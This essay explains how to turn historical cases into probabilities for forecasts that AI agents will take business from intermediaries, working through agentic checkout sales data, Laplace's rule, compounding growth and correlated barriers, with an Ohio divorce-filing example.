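A large company can keep intermediaries out for a long time. Southwest Airlines kept its fares off Expedia until 2025, nearly 30 years after the site opened, because many customers were willing to visit Southwest's own website. Amazon's customers may be just as loyal. But if rivals that allow agents start taking sales from it, Amazon will have a reason to negotiate. There is perhaps a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 it will let at least one other company's agent complete purchases on its American site, probably in return for a fee or control over how the agent displays its products.

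## Turning the findings into a probability

Two people can agree on everything that happened to MYCIN, TradeLens and Betterment and still give AI agents very different odds. They can at least find out where they disagree if both work through the same steps:

1. State the claim so that a stranger could score it, with an intermediary, a function, a measure, a threshold and a date.
2. Choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases to treat as similar.
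3. Take the base rate, the share of those cases in which the forecast event happened.
4. Adjust the estimate for each barrier that is weaker or stronger now than it was in those cases.
5. Check the result against current data.
6. Set dates for revising it, and write down beforehand what would change it.

A forecaster should adjust the base rate only for what has changed since the earlier forecasts. Doctors already had licences when MYCIN failed, so the base rate includes the effect of licensing, and lowering it because doctors have licences would count that effect twice.

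### Choosing the past cases

Reference-class forecasting means starting from the record of similar cases. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained the reason for it in 1993 with a story about a team Kahneman had belonged to, which was writing a school course on decision-making. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic guess, and the team ended up taking eight years.

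Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. In 2004 he helped the British government compare the budgets of 46 railway projects with their final costs. Under the resulting guidance, planners who expect a railway to cost £100 million should budget £140 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or £157 million for an 80% chance.

Forecasts about intermediaries have far fewer cases behind them. None of the forecasts that blockchains, expert systems and robo-advisers would replace intermediaries came true, but three failures don't make a fourth certain. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction for small samples. If an event happened in *s* of *n* cases, the chance that it happens next time is

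*(s + 1) / (n + 2)*

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It is the right correction if every possible rate seemed equally likely before the first case.

| Reference class | Cases | Intermediary lost business | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchains, expert systems, robo-advisers | 3 | 0 | 1/5, or 20% |
| The same, plus travel agents, stockbrokers and newspapers | 6 | 3 | 1/2, or 50% |
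| The same, plus estate agents | 7 | 3 | 4/9, or 44% |
| Only the intermediaries that needed a licence | 5 | 1 | 2/7, or 29% |
| Only those with a standard product whose customers could switch alone | 3 | 3 | 4/5, or 80% |

The same seven cases can therefore support figures from 20% to 80%. The 20% is too low as a general base rate because it comes from three forecasts that people remember because they failed. The 50% results from the choice to compare three failures with three successes. The 80% relies on a pattern identified after the results were known. For a licensed profession, 29% is the most defensible of the five figures, though it rests on a single success, among stockbrokers.

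Three cases leave a lot of doubt, even if they are well chosen. Under Laplace's assumption, if none of the three is a success, there is still a 5% chance that the true success rate is above 53%.

### How accurate technology forecasts have been

If the reference class is a list of predictions written down before the outcomes were known, nobody can choose the cases to favour one answer. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, including home computers and human hibernation. Richard Albright had a panel score the list and published the results in 2002. About 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications had come true by 2000, but fewer than half of those in other fields had. This gives some support to forecasts of what computers will be able to do. But most of the list was about what would be invented, so it can't show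 how often an invention puts a trade out of business.

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Forecasts about companies and products did better than those about investment or geopolitics.

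Very few of these forecasts were about market share. One, in the 2021 edition, was that JAX, a programming tool for AI, would grow from 1% to 5% of new projects in an index of research code. A year later, its share was below 1%.

The forecasters found that their misses were mostly about timing and less often about direction. For example, they predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, and this happened later than they predicted. Forecasters have an interest in describing their wrong predictions as merely early. Still, these timing errors are a reason to give separate probabilities for several dates, so that a missed deadline doesn't settle the whole question.

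### A retail forecast

In October 2025 the same authors predicted that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout (purchases that an agent completes). The prediction also required $5 billion of spending on advertising aimed at agents. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a newsletter article about that edition, listed the retail forecast among those that seemed "like matters of course". In January Prosus (2026), a technology investor, predicted that a major retailer would report 10%.

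The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* graded the 5% forecast a miss. The closest thing to supporting evidence was a statement by the founder of Instinct, a shopping agent, that it handled roughly $1 billion a year. Wahba reports that in November Target's chief executive told analysts agentic shopping still accounted for only a small amount of sales.

The 5% threshold is still good because it is easy to score. According to the State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, reaching it at one major retailer is enough, but sales that AI merely influenced do not count. That exclusion matters a great deal because the same article cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents influenced about 20% of online holiday sales in 2025. EMARKETER, a research firm, expected AI platforms to account for only 1.5% of US online retail sales in 2026. *Shopify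 Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a much lower estimate by the consultancy Bain for purchases by agents. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives the lowest figure for agents' share, one order in 6,150.

| What the estimate counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Online holiday sales that AI influenced, 2025 (Salesforce) | 20% |
| US online retail sales through AI platforms, 2026 (EMARKETER) | 1.5% |
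| Purchases by agents, as a share of online transactions worldwide (Bain) | 0.4% |
| The same purchases, as a share of value (Bain) | 0.2% |
| Agents' orders as a share of payments, Black Friday weekend (from Stripe's figures) | 0.05% |
| Agents' orders as a share of all orders, Black Friday 2026 (Manic) | 0.016% |

The 0.05% is a rough estimate because it divides AI agents' orders in 2026 by Stripe's total for 2025. Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Over the same weekend in 2025, it processed more than $40 billion in total, up from $31 billion in 2024. If the total grew as fast again, the share for 2026 is closer to 0.04%.

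Other problems make the estimated share too low. The $40 billion includes payments that no shopping agent would make, such as companies' software subscriptions. The $20 million covers only purchases through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, as FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) explains. Agents' share of ordinary shopping could easily be several times higher, which would bring it close to Bain's 0.2%.

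To go from 0.05% to 5%, agents' share must rise a hundredfold. The time this takes depends on yearly growth:

*years = log(target share / present share) / log(yearly growth)*

| Growth in agents' share each year | Starting from 0.05% | Starting from 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 4.6 years |

A fourfold error in the starting point changes the answer by two years if annual growth is twofold, but by only seven months if it is tenfold. The growth rate therefore deserves most of the attention.

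### Why the 197-fold rise will not continue

Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, found in *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) that agents placed 197 times as many orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Their share of spending cannot grow that fast for two years, because it would rise from 0.05% to about 10% of all sales in the first year and to more than 1,900% in the second.

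The rise was so large partly because it started from almost nothing. A shop whose agent orders go from one to 197 has multiplied them 197 times by gaining 196 orders. After the 2025 holidays, Flagship Advisory Partners, a payments consultancy, described payments by agents as at a very early stage of deployment.

New products also account for much of the rise in agent orders. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 and connected it to Link, which let it pay at more than a million businesses and use a single-use virtual card elsewhere. By late November, Muse was placing 53% of the agent orders that Forter detected. Without the one-time boost from Muse's launch, orders would have risen about 93-fold, assuming its users would not have turned to another agent. Agent orders rose sixteenfold between early September and late November, compared with about twelvefold over the whole period before that.

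The newest growth may also be fragile, because most of it came from agents that click through a shop's own pages, which shops can block, as Amazon does. These agents placed 15% of agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23 November. The rest went through protocols that shops had agreed to support. Since total agent orders rose sixteenfold, orders from the clicking agents must have grown roughly 85-fold, while orders through protocols grew about fourfold.

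Ehsan reports that the president of Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, said sales through agents in its Shop app were about 3.3 times those of a year earlier, though Shopify gave no dollar figure. EMARKETER expected spending through AI platforms to nearly quadruple in 2026. Growth of about threefold a year therefore looks more realistic than tenfold for the next year or two, and it will probably slow after that. Online shopping took about twelve years to grow from 0.6% to 5% of American retail sales.

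### What buyers did next

Stripe's data on repeat purchases are more encouraging. FinWave Japan reports that 56% of people who bought something through an agent did so again, and that 78% of those who had made nine purchases made a tenth. That is a better record than voice shopping had. The 56% may rise, because 41% of the agents' customers over the Black Friday weekend were new, and many had hardly had time to buy again. But these early users are probably keener than the people who will try agents later.

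Agent orders are surprisingly large, given that people have good reason to delegate small payments first. Forter found that agent orders averaged $218 in the holiday season, compared with $98 when people bought directly. Stripe's average was $248. Travel explains part of the gap, because flights are expensive and travel made up over 40% of agent spending on Link in early and mid-November. Explaining an order for a $10 phone cable to an agent may also take as long as buying it directly. Still, 72% of the agent orders Forter saw were for less than $200, which suggests that few people are trusting agents with enough money to ruin them.

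### A probability for the 5% threshold

Only one major retailer has to reach the threshold, and one that welcomes agents should have a higher share than the market as a whole. If its share is five times Stripe's 0.05%, or 0.25%, it needs a twentyfold rise to reach 5%. It also has to publish the figure, which a retailer with an impressive number would want to do. The chances below are illustrative and include a 70% chance that the retailer reports its figure.

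| Deadline | Yearly growth needed | Chance of that growth | Chance that the forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 20-fold | 5% | 4% |
| November 2028 | 4.5-fold | 25% | 18% |
| November 2030 | 2.1-fold | 60% | 42% |

The starting share could be much higher than this. If Instinct handles $1 billion a year and has 7% of all agent spending, as it does among Forter's merchants, agents spend about $14 billion a year, or around 1% of American online retail sales. A founder has a strong incentive to choose a generous measure, but anyone who believes the $1 billion figure should raise all three probabilities.

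The research firm Forrester, cited in a Bain & Company brief for banks, expects agents to account for as much as a fifth of US online sales by 2030. Reaching a fifth from 0.05% would require the share to grow about 4.5-fold every year for four years. That is considerably less likely than one retailer passing 5%.

Neither result would prove that retailers had lost business. Companies that earn money by sending customers to retailers, such as search engines and comparison sites, have more to lose.

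### A forecast about professional advice

Most professional advice has no equivalent of Stripe's data, so the forecaster has to rely more on judgement. One example is the claim that by the end of 2030, AI agents will have taken over at least a tenth of the uncontested divorces that lawyers now handle in Ohio, with no lawyer checking each case. Court records show which spouses had a lawyer, and a survey could estimate how many of the others used an agent.

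One way to estimate the chance is to consider each barrier in turn, assuming the earlier ones have been overcome. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Question | Estimate | Slightly more hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulation:** will Ohio let agents prepare and file the papers without a lawyer? | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Liability:** if so, will a company or insurer pay for their mistakes? | 0.6 | 0.7 |
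| **Trust:** if so, will enough couples use an agent instead of a lawyer? | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Integration:** if so, can agents get what they need from courts, banks and employers? | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **All four** (the product) | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Hardly anyone can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance on questions like these, yet moving from one to the other nearly doubles the result. A range of 10% to 20% would therefore be more honest than 11%.

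Multiplying also gives a low number when a forecast has many steps, even if each step is likely. Splitting the same forecast into ten steps with an 80% chance each would also give 11%. Multiplying also assumes that all four conditions are necessary. If couples can get good help from an ordinary chatbot and file the papers themselves, lawyers could lose the work even if Ohio changes nothing. A separate 10% chance of that would raise the estimate from 11% to 19%.

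### Barriers that fall together

A more serious mistake is to estimate each barrier separately and then multiply the results as if the barriers were independent. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, agents build up a long public record of reliable work. In the other, a badly handled case causes a scandal. The overall chance for each barrier is the same as before.

| Barrier | Overall chance that it falls | If agents have a good record | If there is a scandal |
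|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Liability | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Trust | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Integration | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.11 if independent | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The true chance is the average of 0.52 and 0.01, or about 0.26. Multiplying the overall chances would give less than half of that, because it treats the barriers as independent. They tend to fall together or not at all, since a good record would persuade judges, insurers and clients at the same time.

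Each of the earlier questions includes "if so" to prevent this error. A forecaster who has just assumed that Ohio's courts accept agents and that insurers cover them should be more optimistic about clients' trust than the latest opinion poll suggests. But it is easy to forget the assumption and answer from the poll.

Clearing one barrier can make another harder to clear, and then multiplying their separate probabilities gives too high a probability of clearing both. A bank that has to refund agents' mistakes, for example, has more reason to block agents.

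A forecaster can check this result against the base rate, which for licensed intermediaries was 29%, or odds of 0.4 to 1. Suppose the forecaster thinks cheaper integration raises the odds by half, but the rules on practising law are strict enough to halve them. The odds become 0.3 to 1, or 23%. Since the other method gave between 11% and 26%, an estimate of around 20% seems reasonable. If the two methods had given 5% and 60%, the forecaster would need to find out why they differed before using either.

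### Common errors

Agents can become more capable without being more widely used, though people often confuse ability with adoption. Agents became far better at freelance projects between October 2025 and November 2026, but the 5% retail forecast failed over nearly the same period. Low sales in 2026, in turn, are weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2030.

Vague claims are hard to score. Someone could judge the prediction that AI would "transform holiday shopping" right by citing Salesforce's 20%, or dismiss it as hype by citing one order in 6,150. Retailers and AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer the 20% figure.

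Another error is to assume that a barrier will last for the whole forecast period. EMARKETER once named Shopify among the companies starting to resist outside agents, but by November 2026 Shopify's president was saying that all the major personal agents were partners. The share of Americans using AI to research products rose from 36% in March 2025 to 59% in the latest survey by Bain & Company, which also found them more willing to buy through AI companies. If a barrier has a 20% chance of falling each year, it is more likely than not to be gone after four years.

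Finally, people dismiss a technology because an earlier attempt at it failed. The online grocer Webvan went bankrupt in 2001, and many investors concluded that Americans did not want to buy food online. Americans now buy tens of billions of dollars' worth a year that way. Webvan's failure was good evidence that an online grocer could not survive with expensive warehouses and too few customers, so a forecaster in 2010 needed to ask whether those problems still existed.

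### When to revise the estimate

The State of AI Report, which normally comes out in October, has published nine forecasts that it will grade in its 2027 edition. Two of them would remove obstacles to agents if they came true. The table combines these two with other signs that have dates attached.

| When | What to check | How to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Booking's and Expedia's revenue for the last quarter of 2026 | A fall of 10% would be a reason to raise estimates for travel sharply |
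| March 2027 | Median commission of home buyers' agents in large cities | If it is below 1%, raise estimates for expensive, unusual purchases |
| October 2027 | Whether Visa or Mastercard has a dispute rule that assigns liability for agents' purchases | If so, raise the retail estimate |
| October 2027 | Whether a US state makes businesses accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents | If so, raise estimates for errands that involve several companies |
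| 26–29 November 2027 | Agents' orders through Stripe's Link | $60 million would mean threefold growth. Lower the retail estimate below $40 million and raise it above $200 million |

When a sign appears, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the sign is if the forecast will come true than if it won't. The 42% chance for November 2030 means odds of 0.72 to 1. If agent orders of $200 million are three times as likely when a retailer later passes 5% as when none does, seeing them raises the odds to 2.2 to 1, or a 68% chance. The estimate should also fall a little when an expected sign fails to appear. Two signs with the same cause, such as a jump in orders at both Stripe and Forter after another launch like Muse, should count as one.

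Writing the thresholds down early prevents arguments about what a result means. After Black Friday 2026, two people quoted by Landymore judged the same $20 million figure for agents' purchases differently. The start-up founder Brian Stempeck called the growth "definitely disappointing", while Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said the company was happy with the growth of "a three-month-old technology".
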